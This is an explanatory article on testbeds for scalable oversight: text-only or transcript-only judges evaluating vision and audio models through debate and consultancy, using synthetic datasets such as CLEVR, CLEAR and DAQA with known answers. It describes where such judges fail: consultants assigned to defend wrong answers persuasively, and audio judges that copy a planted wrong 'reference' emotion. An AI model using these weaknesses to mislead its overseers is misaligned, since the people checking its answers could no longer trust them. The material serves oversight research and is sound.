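# Testbeds with known answers for studying oversight by judges who cannot see or hear the input

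## What does it mean to oversee a model whose input you cannot see?

A vision-language model takes in pictures and text and replies in text. Suppose one receives a photograph of a kitchen counter with the question "What colour is the mug next to the kettle?" and replies "red". A second model, which handles only text, has to decide whether to accept that reply. It can read the question, the reply and anything else the first model writes, but it cannot see the photograph. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) uses a setup like this, in which "sighted" models argue about a picture and a "blind" language model decides between them.

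Some blind and low-vision people are in this position every day, when they use services such as Be My AI and Seeing AI to get descriptions of their surroundings, post and medicines. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) gives examples of a model mistaking a cleaning product for shampoo, confusing "6mg" with "8mg", and describing a family picture in an empty frame. A sighted person would notice these errors at a glance, but blind and low-vision users, as *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) puts it, have no independent way to confirm that the output is accurate.

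The *overseer* is the person or model that must decide whether another model's answer is right. In experiments, the overseer is usually called the *judge*. *Modality asymmetry* means that the overseen model receives an input, such as an image or a recording, that the overseer does not. The *ground truth* is the correct answer, which an experimenter knows and keeps from the judge. A *testbed* is a fixed set of tasks, answers and rules that researchers can use to score and compare oversight methods.

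Checking a model in this way is one case of *scalable oversight*, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task calls for. Many proposed solutions use the strong model's own abilities. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game called *debate*, in which two models receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge who has read the exchange picks the winner. Only one model can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

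*Consultancy* drops one of the two speakers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline in which a single expert argues for one answer, the judge may question the expert, and chance decides beforehand whether that answer is right or wrong. The random assignment makes the consultant a deliberate worst case. It represents a model that has learned to sound truthful because the people rating its answers could not tell true answers from plausible ones. In other versions, such as Adhikari and Lapata's, the consultant argues for the answer it would give anyway. This makes a large difference to a judge who cannot see the picture, because a reasonably accurate model's own choice of "red" is already some evidence of red, while a randomly assigned "red" is no evidence.

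### Missing information and missing skill

An overseer can fail because it lacks the information needed to answer the question, or because it has all that information but cannot work out the answer.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from text. A system retrieved three passages about house building and then told a user that they gave no way to determine the cost of adding a second floor, although one of them gave a price range per square foot. A judge model that read only this answer found no fault with it. The answer was fluent and declined to guess, as a careful system should when it lacks the facts, so the error could be found only by comparing the answer with the passages. When the judge received the passages, it flagged the answer.

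For missing skill, the standard illustration is a coded message. An interceptor who holds an encrypted letter has, in one sense, everything. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that the usual measure of information, Claude Shannon's, imagines an observer with unlimited computing power, and so counts the encrypted letter as exactly as informative as the plain one. They replace that observer with one who can use only a certain family $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules, and define the usable information that an input $X$ carries about an answer $Y$ as

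$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average surprise at the true answer that any rule in the family achieves given $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest that any achieves without it. The difference is close to zero for a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting the letter raises the difference sharply without adding any facts. The computation makes information already in the letter usable, so time, tools or a cleverer judge can overcome a lack of skill.

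Reasoning cannot supply information about the photograph that the judge never received. Let $Y$ be the true colour of the mug, $M$ everything the judge has received, and $Z$ the judge's verdict after any amount of reasoning. Because the judge computes $Z$ from $M$ alone, the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, gives $I(Z;Y) \le I(M;Y)$. The verdict therefore cannot carry more information about the colour than $M$ does. Kumar and colleagues reach the same conclusion for judge models in general.

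An example with invented numbers shows how the inequality limits a judge. Suppose mugs are red or blue equally often, and the vision-language model outputs "red" for 90% of red mugs and 30% of blue ones. A judge who knows these rates and is told "red" should put the probability that the mug is red at $0.9/(0.9+0.3)$, or 75%. If the judge has no other information about the mug, further reflection cannot improve on 75%. Now replace the model with a consultant who defends a colour chosen by coin flip and is equally persuasive either way. The consultant argues for "red" equally often for red and blue mugs, so the judge stays at 50%. In the theory of Xu and colleagues, the consultant's argument has zero usable information for every family of rules, because it is statistically independent of the correct answer.

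A judge still has knowledge of its own, so it can guess that a banana is yellow without seeing it. Kumar and colleagues treat such knowledge as a second channel that is partial and unreliable. It is least useful when the picture is unusual. The judge also still has to reason well about the information it does receive. For example, a careless judge will miss a contradiction between the third and ninth statements of a long exchange. A judge under modality asymmetry therefore usually has both missing information and imperfect reasoning, and a wrong verdict alone is not enough to tell which of the two caused it.

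The literature does not always distinguish the two by name. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) divides its tasks partly along this line. In its "extractive" tasks, the debaters have an article that the judge lacks. In its "closed" tasks, everyone has the same question and the gap is one of skill. In its "multimodal" tasks, the judge sees the image too, so a debate about images need not involve modality asymmetry.

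*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) treats the judge's disadvantage as one of skill, since the judge sees a programming or logic problem with its proposed solution and has to verify the solution rather than recover hidden information. The paper also distinguishes between treating a speech as a claim to check and treating it as testimony to summarise. A judge who can see a program can always, in principle, check what a speech says about it, but when the input is a photograph the judge cannot see, much of what the judge reads can only be testimony unless something in the procedure turns it into a claim the judge can test.

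### What can help a judge who cannot look

A method can help the judge only if it provides information that depends on what the picture shows. Questions, rival witnesses and fragments of the evidence can all provide such information, to very different degrees.

The easiest method is to check for consistency. The judge asks how many mugs there are, what stands to the left of the kettle, and whether the red mug has a handle, then sees whether the answers fit together. If the model has invented an object, its further answers about that object have to be consistent to pass. Blind users have worked out similar methods themselves. According to Chen and colleagues, they photograph the object again from another angle or against another background, put the same image through several apps, use touch or smell, and grow suspicious of details that don't belong, such as an accordion in a kitchen. Retaking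 a photograph does more than repeating a question, because it gives the model new input and another chance to be right. But a model that misreads a label the same way every time will pass all checks of this type.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model replies. In their example, an organiser tests whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts by picking one of its $J$ requirements at random and comparing it with fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, she finds it with probability at least $1/J$, and further random draws raise that probability. If one requirement in ten is broken, thirty independent draws miss every fault only about 4% of the time. On this view, questions that merely ask for clarification can guide later checks but are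 not evidence themselves. The standard is hard to meet for the judge of the kitchen photograph, who has no fixed records to consult. Asking about the handle may well expose a careless model, but the probability that it would expose a model that lies carefully is unknown.

A well-known example from cryptography shows that the standard is not hopeless even when a judge lacks one of the senses. A colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that they differ in colour. He shows the friend one ball, hides both behind his back, brings out one of the two at random and asks whether he has switched. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times running is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the man can be nearly certain that the balls differ, though he never learns what colour either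 one is. The test depends on his control over the input, so a judge who only reads a finished transcript cannot run it. An overseer who could secretly mirror or swap image files before passing them to a model might run a similar test. It would show that the model can tell the files apart, but not that a claim such as "the mug is red" is true.

A judge who cannot see the input can also learn from disagreements between models that can. If two models have seen the same photograph and one says "red" while the other says "blue", at least one of them is wrong, and the judge knows what to ask about. Debate builds on this by letting an opponent who has seen the picture point out a weak spot that the judge would never find alone. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical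 question.

Still, a judge can learn from a contradiction that something is wrong, but not who is wrong. *Misfitting With AI* (2024), a study of how blind people verify AI results, describes users who compared TapTapSee and Seeing AI, got conflicting answers, and could not always resolve the conflict. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right either, since two models may make the same mistake. Adhikari and Lapata hold debates only on questions where the two models give different answers. This concentrates effort where the judge can help, but the judge never reviews mistakes the models share.

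A judge who cannot see the input is helped most by seeing a piece of it. Two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever uncovers the coin. For inputs too large to show to a person, such as a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters reveal small regions as they argue, provided that the revealed material "cannot be a lie". Michael and colleagues met this condition for text by letting debaters include certified quotations from a story, which the judge could trust to be verbatim. An honest debater can use even one such quotation to challenge an opponent's claims.

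Debaters' evidence is harder to check when the input is an image and the judge reads only text. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in a story, but a judge who cannot see a crop of a photograph has only the debater's description of it. Adhikari and Lapata note that, unlike judges in the earlier text experiments, their judge has no quotations to rely on and must work from the debaters' image descriptions. One way around this is partial access, in which the judge gets a crop or a few cells of the image, or a reduced form of the input such as a transcript of a recording, from a source that the debaters do not control.

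### Why experimenters hide an answer they already know

When the text-only judge accepts the answer "red" in ordinary use, nobody can tell whether it was right without looking at the photograph, and anyone who could look at every photograph would not need the judge. One can record how confident the judge was, how often it sided with the model, or how persuasive people found its reasons. None of these measures accuracy, and a judge easily swayed by fluent errors could do well on all of them. Bowman and colleagues likewise describe overseers of strong models as having many tools but no straightforward way to be certain that any one of their decisions is correct.

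An experimenter can start with an input whose correct answer is already known, withhold the input from the judge, run the debate or questioning, and then compare the verdict with the known answer. Bowman and colleagues follow a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra called sandwiching, in which a model sits between overseers who know less and experts who know more. The experts come in only at the end to assess the result, and existing labels can take their place. Zhang and colleagues' formal model is similar in that every statement has a fixed truth value that neither party may look up during the review. The judge must also have no way to get the answer outside the debate or questioning. Michael and colleagues therefore took their questions from fictional stories, so that general knowledge would almost never reveal the answer.

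Kenton and colleagues object that a judge who merely lacks a text is artificially limited. They argue that future AI systems will probably also differ from people in reasoning, creativity and knowledge, so an experiment that only hides material tests a narrow part of that gap. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) discusses the same point. The objection is strong against generalizing from hidden pictures to supervising superhuman systems. It is much weaker against studying modality asymmetry, because the missing input is the actual difficulty for a blind person with a medicine bottle or a text-only model checking an image model.

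The experimenter can only use inputs with known answers, and these may be unlike the inputs on which an overseer is most needed. The source of the answers also matters, because a program that draws a scene has a complete list of what it drew, while a person who labels a photograph can be mistaken. A judge may be right about the mug only because most mugs in the collection are red, and the score should not credit the debate for that. A judge that does well on coloured blocks in a computer-drawn room might also do badly on a real kitchen counter, and results from the testbed alone cannot settle whether it would.

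## How does a scene generator produce images with known answers?

A scene generator makes a list of objects first and then draws a picture from it, so nobody has to label the picture afterwards.

The best-known dataset of this kind is *CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016), short for Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning. The name also refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the 1900s but was reacting to cues from the people watching him. CLEVR tests whether a vision model works out its answers from the picture or picks up similar cues from elsewhere. It has 100,000 images (70,000 for training, 15,000 for validation and 15,000 for testing) and 999,968 questions, of which 853,554 are unique.

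### From a list of objects to a picture

A CLEVR scene has between three and ten objects. Each is a small or large cube, sphere or cylinder, made of shiny "metal" or matte "rubber", and is gray, red, blue, green, brown, purple, cyan or yellow. That makes 96 possible kinds of object. The generator picks these properties and each object's position on the ground at random. It prevents objects from intersecting, makes sure at least part of each one is visible, and leaves small margins between their centres in the picture so that fewer pairs look level with each other. Blender, a 3D graphics program, then renders the picture, with the lights and camera moved slightly each time.

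The list behind the picture is a *scene graph*. Each object is a node with its attributes, and the edges between nodes show which objects are left of, right of, in front of or behind others. In the text format of *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026), each object is one line, such as `obj(1,131,202,metal,blue,cylinder,small)`, where the numbers give the object's identifier and position in the image. Johnson and colleagues point out that a scene graph could replace the vision part of a question-answering system with "perfect sight".

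Because the attributes are random, knowledge of the world does not help a judge guess them. A CLEVR cylinder, for example, is equally likely to be any of the eight colours.

### From a program to a question

Each question also has a *functional program*, a chain of simple operations that a computer runs on the scene graph to get the answer. Some operations filter a set of objects by colour, size, shape or material. Others find the objects on one side of a given object, count a set, check whether it is empty, look up an attribute, or compare two numbers or attributes. Programs can also branch. *Declarative Knowledge Distillation from Large Language Models for Visual Question Answering Datasets* (Eiter, Hadl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "How many large things are either cyan metallic cylinders or yellow blocks?" One branch finds the cylinders and another finds the blocks. The program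 then merges the two sets, keeps the large objects and counts them.

Take an invented scene with five objects, numbered from left to right:

```
1  large  red    metal   cube
2  small  blue   rubber  sphere
3  small  red    rubber  cylinder
4  large  green  metal   sphere
5  small  blue   metal   cube
```

The question "How many metal things are left of the green sphere?" has this program:

`count(filter_material(metal, relate(left, unique(filter_shape(sphere, filter_color(green, scene()))))))`

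The computer starts with the innermost operation and works outwards.

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| `scene` | objects 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| `filter_color` (green) | object 4 |
| `filter_shape` (sphere) | object 4 |
| `unique` | object 4, now a single object instead of a set |
| `relate` (left) | objects 1, 2 and 3 |
| `filter_material` (metal) | object 1 |
| `count` | 1 |

The answer is 1, the large red cube. No person or vision model looked at a picture to get it. Other people can check the answer key with their own software. Eiter and colleagues, for example, use a fixed set of logical rules that computes the right answer to any question in the dataset, as long as the scene and the question are correctly represented.

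Johnson and colleagues generated a million programs from 90 *question families*, each with one program template and an average of four English wordings. They wrote one or two wordings for each family and had crowd workers rephrase them. A template has up to 19 blanks, some of which can be left empty. In "How many ⟨colour⟩ ⟨material⟩ things are there?", for example, the generator can fill the first blank with "red" and leave the second empty. The question becomes "How many red things are there?", and the material filter is removed from the program. To make a question for a scene, the generator chooses a family, fills in the blanks, runs the program to get the answer, and picks a wording.

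Many ways of filling the blanks produce bad questions. In the five-object scene, "What colour is the metal cube?" is *ill-posed* because there are two metal cubes, one red and one blue. The `unique` operation detects this by raising an error unless it receives exactly one object. "What size is the cylinder left of the green sphere?" is *degenerate*. It has a correct answer, but there is only one cylinder, so the mention of the sphere is unnecessary and the question is easier than it looks. The generator has to avoid both kinds of question, but it can't try every combination because the number grows exponentially with the number of blanks. Instead, it fills the blanks one at a time and uses the scene graph to drop partial questions that can't lead to a good one. For example, if a scene has no spheres, it drops every question about something to the right of "the sphere".

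A generator with weaker checks can produce many questions with unreliable answers. For *VLM-UQBench*, a benchmark that measures how uncertain vision-language models are, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote their own templates for CLEVR scenes and generated 600 questions, 150 each about attributes, existence, counts and spatial relations. Despite a validity check, a later audit against the scene graphs flagged 138 questions. In 93 of these, a phrase such as "the cube" fitted more than one object. Another 24 had several correct answers, and 21 had a wrong answer in the key. Removing the flagged questions left only 56 of the 150 about spatial relations. In an oversight study, errors like these would count against judges who were right.

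In the last step, *rejection sampling*, the generator discards some questions to even out the answers within each family. Suppose 80 of every 100 questions in a yes/no family have the answer "no". If the generator keeps every "yes" question and discards three out of four "no" questions, 20 of each remain, and always guessing "no" is right half the time instead of 80% of the time. Counting questions are harder to balance, because the answer can't be seven in a scene with three objects. The generator can only make their answers more even, and some bias remains that a model trained on the questions alone can exploit.

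### What a scene graph offers an oversight study

Johnson and colleagues built CLEVR to find weaknesses in vision models. No published study seems to have had a text-only judge evaluate debates about its scenes, so this use is still a proposal. The argument for it is that a scene graph can be used to check much more than the final answer.

Suppose a debater defends the answer 2 in the five-object scene by writing that the red cube and the red cylinder are both metal and left of the green sphere. Software can check the four claims in that sentence against the scene graph and find that three are true and one is false, because the cylinder is rubber. The experimenter then knows which claim is false, and can see whether the opponent challenged it and whether the judge relied on it. With only the final answer, the experimenter could tell whether the judge picked the right side, but not why.

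Checking individual claims also exposes right answers reached for wrong reasons. In the same scene, a model that confuses the two spheres and counts the metal things left of the blue one instead of the green one still gets 1. Johnson and colleagues find such cases by removing operations from a question's program and looking for the shortest version that still gives the same answer in that scene, which they call the *effective question*. The seven-operation program here still gives 1 without the colour filter, so this question cannot test whether anyone knows which sphere is green.

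Debaters write ordinary English, so a person or another model has to translate each claim into a program before a computer can check it. The translation can introduce errors, and some claims have no counterpart in the scene graph. For example, "The cylinder looks rather dull" may be an honest hint about the cylinder's material, but the graph has no entry for dullness.

The experimenter can also control how hard the questions are by changing the number of objects, adding spatial relations or using branching programs. Longer questions are not always harder. For the 2016 models, accuracy on attribute questions fell as effective questions got longer, but not as programs got longer. Some spatial questions also have a shortcut. If the front half of the image has only one purple cube, a model can find "the purple cube in front of the yellow sphere" without looking at the sphere. Johnson and colleagues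 detect these questions by replacing "in front of the sphere" with "in the front half of the image" in each program, rerunning it, and checking whether the answer stays the same.

Finally, the experimenter can make new scenes at any time. CLEVR's questions and answers have been public for about ten years, so a recent model may have been trained on them. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025), a survey of how researchers test multimodal models, contrasts fixed public test sets with tests that keep adding new items, which make memorising old ones much less useful. A scene generator needs little more than computing time to produce new items. A model trained on thousands of CLEVR pictures will still have some advantage on new scenes, though, because the shapes and question wordings will resemble those in its training data.

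### Where the answer key can differ from what a viewer sees

The key is exact about the scene graph, but a person looking at the picture may reasonably disagree with it, most often about position. Johnson and colleagues found it difficult to generate questions that used words like "behind" the way people do, so they chose a simple geometric rule. Let $v$ be the direction in which the camera points, projected onto the ground, and let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the ground positions of objects $a$ and $b$. Then $a$ is behind $b$ whenever

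$$v \cdot (p_a - p_b) > 0.$$

The answer key counts $a$ as behind $b$ if $a$ is further away from the camera along that direction, even when $a$ is at the far left of the picture and $b$ is at the far right. Most people would say that those two objects are beside each other.

"Left" and "right" follow a similar rule, and perspective can make them misleading. Suppose one object is 10 metres in front of the camera and 2 metres to the right of its line of sight, and another is 5 metres in front and 1.5 metres to the right. On the ground, the first object is further to the right. In the picture, it appears to the left of the second, because distant objects appear closer to the centre. A debater who honestly describes the picture could therefore make a claim that is false according to the scene graph.

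The remedy is to tell the debaters and the judge exactly what spatial words such as "behind" mean, and to leave out borderline cases. *CVT-Bench* (Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026), which uses 100 new scenes made with CLEVR's rendering pipeline, applies a minimum margin to spatial relations and accepts a second answer when a relation is close to the boundary. Accepting these alternatives raised scores on the synthetic scenes by less than half a point out of 100, so borderline positions need not distort the results much. That figure does not cover viewers who use "behind" in a different sense.

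Partly hidden objects cause a second kind of disagreement. CLEVR requires only that some part of each object is visible, so the answer key may count a cylinder that shows up as a thin strip behind a large cube. Vellamcheti and colleagues ask no questions about objects with less than 5% of their area visible, but 43 of their 100 scenes still contain partly hidden objects. An experimenter checking whether a debater lied has to allow for the possibility that the debater could not see the object properly.

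### How current models score

In a debate or consultancy study, the models that see the picture should be accurate enough to be useful but still make enough mistakes to need an overseer. Current models' accuracy on CLEVR-type scenes ranges from perfect to very poor, depending on the question.

Models often make almost no mistakes on the easiest questions, which leaves a judge little or nothing to catch. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested five small open models on left, right, above and below in three sets of simple synthetic scenes. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 100% on all three sets, and three of the other models scored at least 96%. The exception, Pixtral-12B, scored between 55% and 63%, although it was the largest of the five. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj likewise describe accuracy on the standard CLEVR test as close to its ceiling, with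 drops when shapes and colours appear in new combinations.

Questions that combine two counts are much harder. In *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) took pairs of official CLEVR counting questions about the same scene and asked models to compare the two counts, add them or find the difference. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 37.5% correctly and Molmo2-O-7B 32.4%. To find out why, the researchers also tested the steps separately. Given the two true counts and no picture, Qwen answered 94.5% correctly and Molmo 99.0%. When asked only for the two counts, Qwen got both right 56.3% of the time and Molmo 20.9%.

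These results suggest that a text-only judge would have little trouble with the arithmetic but would lack reliable counts. They also show that a model can answer wrongly even when it can see the objects. In 46% of its errors, Qwen had passed both separate tests on the same question but failed when it had to do everything at once. A judge who asked such a model for each count separately might get better information than the model's answer provides.

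Questions about unseen viewpoints are also hard for larger models. Vellamcheti and colleagues show a model one picture of a scene and ask how pairs of objects would be arranged from another position. They score the answers with F1, which combines the share of stated relations that are true with the share of true relations that the model stated. From images, and across all viewpoints, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.2 out of 100, GPT-5.2 scored 80.3, and Kimi K2.5 and two versions of Qwen 3.5 scored between 71 and 73. Quarter turns are particularly hard. A half turn only swaps left with right and front with behind, but after a quarter turn, an object that was in front is to one side. Models also do worse when a prompt contains many scenes. With twenty scenes, Gemini's score fell to 68.2. Newer versions of some of these models are available, so the top scores are probably out of date.

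The same experiment suggests how much a judge could learn by looking for contradictions, without access to the picture. Vellamcheti and colleagues checked whether all of a model's answers about a scene, 57 on average, could be true of a single arrangement of objects. Averaged over the five models and three input formats, the answers were consistent in 46.3% of cases, but in 43.0% of all cases they were consistent and still contained an error. So even a perfect search for contradictions would find nothing in a little under half of the cases with errors. It would help least with Gemini, the best model, whose answers from images were consistent in 97% of scenes, although its F1 score shows that it still made mistakes.

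### Why the experts should be neither perfect nor poor

If two models never make mistakes, they never disagree, and a study that relies on natural disagreements has no debates to judge. If two models are each right 99% of the time and make mistakes independently, 10,000 questions would produce only about 200 disagreements. The experimenter could easily generate more scenes, but the disagreements would probably cluster around partly hidden objects and nearly level positions, where the answer key is also most open to dispute.

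Poor experts cause the opposite problem. If the two models that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested on pairs of counts made independent mistakes, exactly one would be right on about 46% of the questions, and both would be wrong on about 42%. Models tend to struggle with the same crowded scenes, so both are probably wrong more often than that. When both are wrong, a judge who has to pick one of their answers cannot be right, however good the debate is. A low score would then reflect the experts more than the oversight method.

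Experimenters can raise or lower a model's accuracy. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained models to write down the relevant counts before the final answer, which fixed over 90% of the cases where a model had passed the separate tests but failed the whole question. To get more mistakes from a strong model, experimenters can ask about two counts or an unseen viewpoint, or damage the picture. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that scattering black and white pixels over CLEVR images turned right answers into wrong ones on 40.9% of attribute questions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But they did not measure how often people could still answer from the damaged pictures, and a debater who can't make out a cube's colour can't give the judge reliable evidence about it. Experimenters can also leave the models as they are and assign one of them to defend a wrong answer. This guarantees a dispute on every question, but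 the judge then faces assigned lies, which may be easier or harder to detect than the mistakes a model makes by itself.

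## What do synthetic audio datasets offer, and how do they differ from images?

A program can assemble a sound recording from a list of sounds, just as CLEVR's generator draws a picture from a list of objects. *CLEAR* (Compositional Language and Elementary Acoustic Reasoning; Abdelnour, Salvi and Rouat, 2018) adapts the CLEVR software to do this. Each CLEAR scene is a row of ten musical notes picked at random from 56 recordings of real cellos, clarinets, flutes, trumpets and violins. The scene's list gives each note's instrument, pitch, loudness, brightness (how sharp or mellow it sounds) and place in the sequence. The generator then adds faint noise and a simulated room echo.

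The questions come from 942 templates with functional programs like CLEVR's, except that "before" and "after" replace the spatial relations. The largest version has 50,000 scenes and two million questions.

Here is an invented scene, shortened to six notes:

```
1  clarinet  G   loud   bright
2  violin    D   quiet  dark
3  flute     A   quiet  bright
4  clarinet  C#  quiet  dark
5  flute     E   loud   bright
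6  trumpet   G   loud   bright
```

One example question in the CLEAR paper is "What is the position of the flute that plays after the second clarinet?" Take a sequence of six notes in which notes 1 and 4 are clarinets and notes 3 and 5 are flutes. The program finds the clarinets, selects the second one (note 4), collects the notes after it (5 and 6), keeps the flutes (note 5), checks that only one is left and returns its position, "fifth". If note 3 were not a flute, the question would be degenerate, because a listener could find the only flute without noticing any clarinet. If note 6 were also a flute, the question would be ill-posed, because two flutes would play after the second clarinet.

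Time order is easier to define than position in a picture. CLEAR's notes never overlap, so their order is unambiguous, whereas two viewers can disagree about whether one cube is "behind" another. Loudness and brightness are harder to define because they vary continuously, while the answer key has only two values for each. Abdelnour and colleagues lowered notes of middling loudness by 10 decibels to widen the gap between "loud" and "quiet", and asked about brightness only where a note was clearly bright or dark.

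### Everyday sounds and new recordings

*Temporal Reasoning via Audio Question Answering* (Fayek and Johnson, 2019) introduced a second dataset, DAQA, built from 400 recordings of everyday events such as barking dogs, slamming doors and passing fire engines. Each clip joins 5 to 12 events and lasts from about ten seconds to three minutes. The 54 question templates focus on order, duration and loudness, as in "What was the sound before the human speaking?" Short Python programs compute the answers from the list of events.

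Everyday sounds can be hard to count. Two door slams in a row are clearly two events, but two stretches of crowd babble sound like one. Fayek and Johnson therefore rejected any clip that placed two continuous sounds of the same type side by side. They also discarded questions to even out the answers, as CLEVR's generator does. After this, a network that read only the questions scored 44.5%, compared with 39.7% for always giving the most common answer to each question template, so a judge who cannot hear the clip would gain little from the wording alone.

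CLEAR and DAQA both use the same recordings in their training and test scenes, so a model can learn to recognise a particular recording of a flute instead of learning what flutes sound like. *NAAQA* (Abdelnour, Rouat and Salvi, 2021) introduces CLEAR2 to fix this. It has 135 recordings for training and another 135, with different players, instruments and microphones, for testing. Its scenes last 4 to 18 seconds and contain 5 to 15 notes separated by random silences. One version of the paper's neural network, which answers questions about sounds, scored 90.2% on validation scenes and 79.0% on test scenes. The unfamiliar recordings probably account for most of the drop.

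The CLEAR2 scenes are short so that people can do the task too. Abdelnour and colleagues point out that it would be unreasonable to ask somebody whether a flute plays before the sixth violin in a two-minute clip. A viewer can look back at any part of a picture, but a listener has to remember the sequence or replay it. This demand on memory matters if an oversight study uses people as the comparison group that hears everything.

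The same team tried to rebuild DAQA but recovered only 358 of its 400 sounds, because some of its source YouTube videos were gone. A sound generator can make as many new scenes as an image generator, but only from recordings that are still available.

The best published scores were 89.97% on CLEAR in 2018, 88.86% on DAQA in 2019 and 79.5% on CLEAR2 in 2021. Researchers got these scores by training small networks on each dataset's own questions, which for CLEAR numbered over a million. The scores don't indicate how a general-purpose audio model would do today.

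### What a transcript leaves out

Unlike pictures, speech has a standard text version, the transcript, which gives a text-only judge partial access to a recording. A transcript keeps the words but drops the tone of voice, timing and background sound. If a caller says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice while a smoke alarm sounds, the transcript contains only "I'm fine". How much is lost depends on the recording. A lecture transcript has most of what a listener needs, but a transcript of a CLEAR scene would be blank.

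A judge who reads only transcripts can therefore look competent for a long time. *Hearing Between the Lines* (Chandra, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two judges could predict which of two spoken replies people had preferred. Both judges used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, but one read transcripts and the other heard the audio. On the SpeakBench dataset, the transcript judge scored 59.8% and the listening judge 51.4%. On the S2S-Arena dataset, both scored about 79%.

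Chandra and colleagues concluded that the human preferences mostly reflected what the replies said. They then had raters assess content, voice quality and *paralinguistics* (tone, emphasis, rhythm and other aspects of delivery) separately. Each verdict had four options, so guessing would score 25%. On SpeakBench, the transcript judge matched the raters 60.4% of the time on content but only 29.8% on paralinguistics. On S2S-Arena, the figures were 57.0% and 35.4%. The overall scores had not shown how poorly the transcript judge assessed delivery. On paralinguistics, the listening judge scored lower than the transcript judge on SpeakBench (21.4%) and slightly higher on S2S-Arena (37.7%).

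Some questions can be answered without even a transcript. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a benchmark question that asks for the source of "the moo sound". They tested eight audio models on three benchmarks and found that the models kept 60–72% of their accuracy without any audio. This range overstates the problem, because guessing alone scores about 25%. The models kept 29–45% of their accuracy above chance. That is still enough to spoil an oversight study, because the judge or the debate would get credit for answers that the question gave away.

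Foo and colleagues also cut the clips into equal pieces, tested each piece separately, and found that only 3.0–4.2% of the items that needed audio needed the whole clip. This figure probably understates the need for context, because an item counted as solvable from a fragment if the model was right on any one piece. Five independent guesses among four options would include a correct one 76% of the time. Average accuracy on half-clips is a safer guide. On the MMAU benchmark, it was 68.3% for questions about sounds, compared with 72.8% for full clips, and 57.5% for questions about speech, compared with 67.2%. Short excerpts may therefore let a judge settle many questions about background sounds, but fewer about speech.

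### Judges that receive audio and don't use it

To find out what a judge loses by not hearing a recording, researchers need a comparison judge who does hear it. Two audits from 2026 found that many audio models make poor comparison judges because they rely on the text even when the answer is in the sound.

*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) used text-to-speech software to voice each of 189 sentences in two contrasting emotions, such as anger and sadness, with a suitable reply for each version. The judge heard one version and chose between the two replies. The words were identical, so a judge who read only the transcript would make the same choice for both versions and be right for exactly one of them.

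Without a hint about what to listen for, all eleven models scored between 48.8% and 55.2%. When the prompt told them to attend to emotion and delivery, the best model, Gemini-3-Pro, reached 65.3%. It scored 91.0% when it heard both versions and had to match them with the replies. It could evidently hear the difference but often failed to use it when it heard only one version. In the original task, it still chose the wrong reply on 26% of the items where, in other tests, it could both name the emotion and pick the right reply when told the emotion in words.

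A harder set used whole conversations in which the right reply depended on when the user became frustrated. No model that heard one version of a conversation scored above 54.5%.

The answer key in this audit comes from the instructions given to the speech software, so it's only right if listeners can hear the intended emotion. Miller and colleagues had five people do a sample of each task. They scored 88–92% on the conversations but 62–100% on the single sentences, some of which may be ambiguous. Human recordings of the single sentences produced a very similar pattern of model errors, so synthetic speech is not the main cause of the errors. Some of the audited models are no longer the newest available, and newer ones may do better.

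*Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested how judges respond when text contradicts the sound. Six judges received 240 clips of actors expressing one of eight emotions, and each prompt included a wrong emotion as a "reference". If a judge ignored the reference and made mistakes at random, about 14% of those mistakes would match it.

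GPT-Audio repeated the wrong emotion 99% of the time when it appeared as a hint in the scoring instructions, and 45% of the time when it came after the question. Gemini-3-Flash repeated it in 58–85% of cases, depending on its place in the prompt. Audio-Flamingo-3, which was best at recognising emotions from sound alone, repeated it in 16–41% of cases. When asked which of four languages a speaker was using, five of the six judges followed a wrong reference no more often than chance. Most judges could easily identify the language from the recording, so they seem to follow the text mainly when they can't easily tell the answer from the audio.

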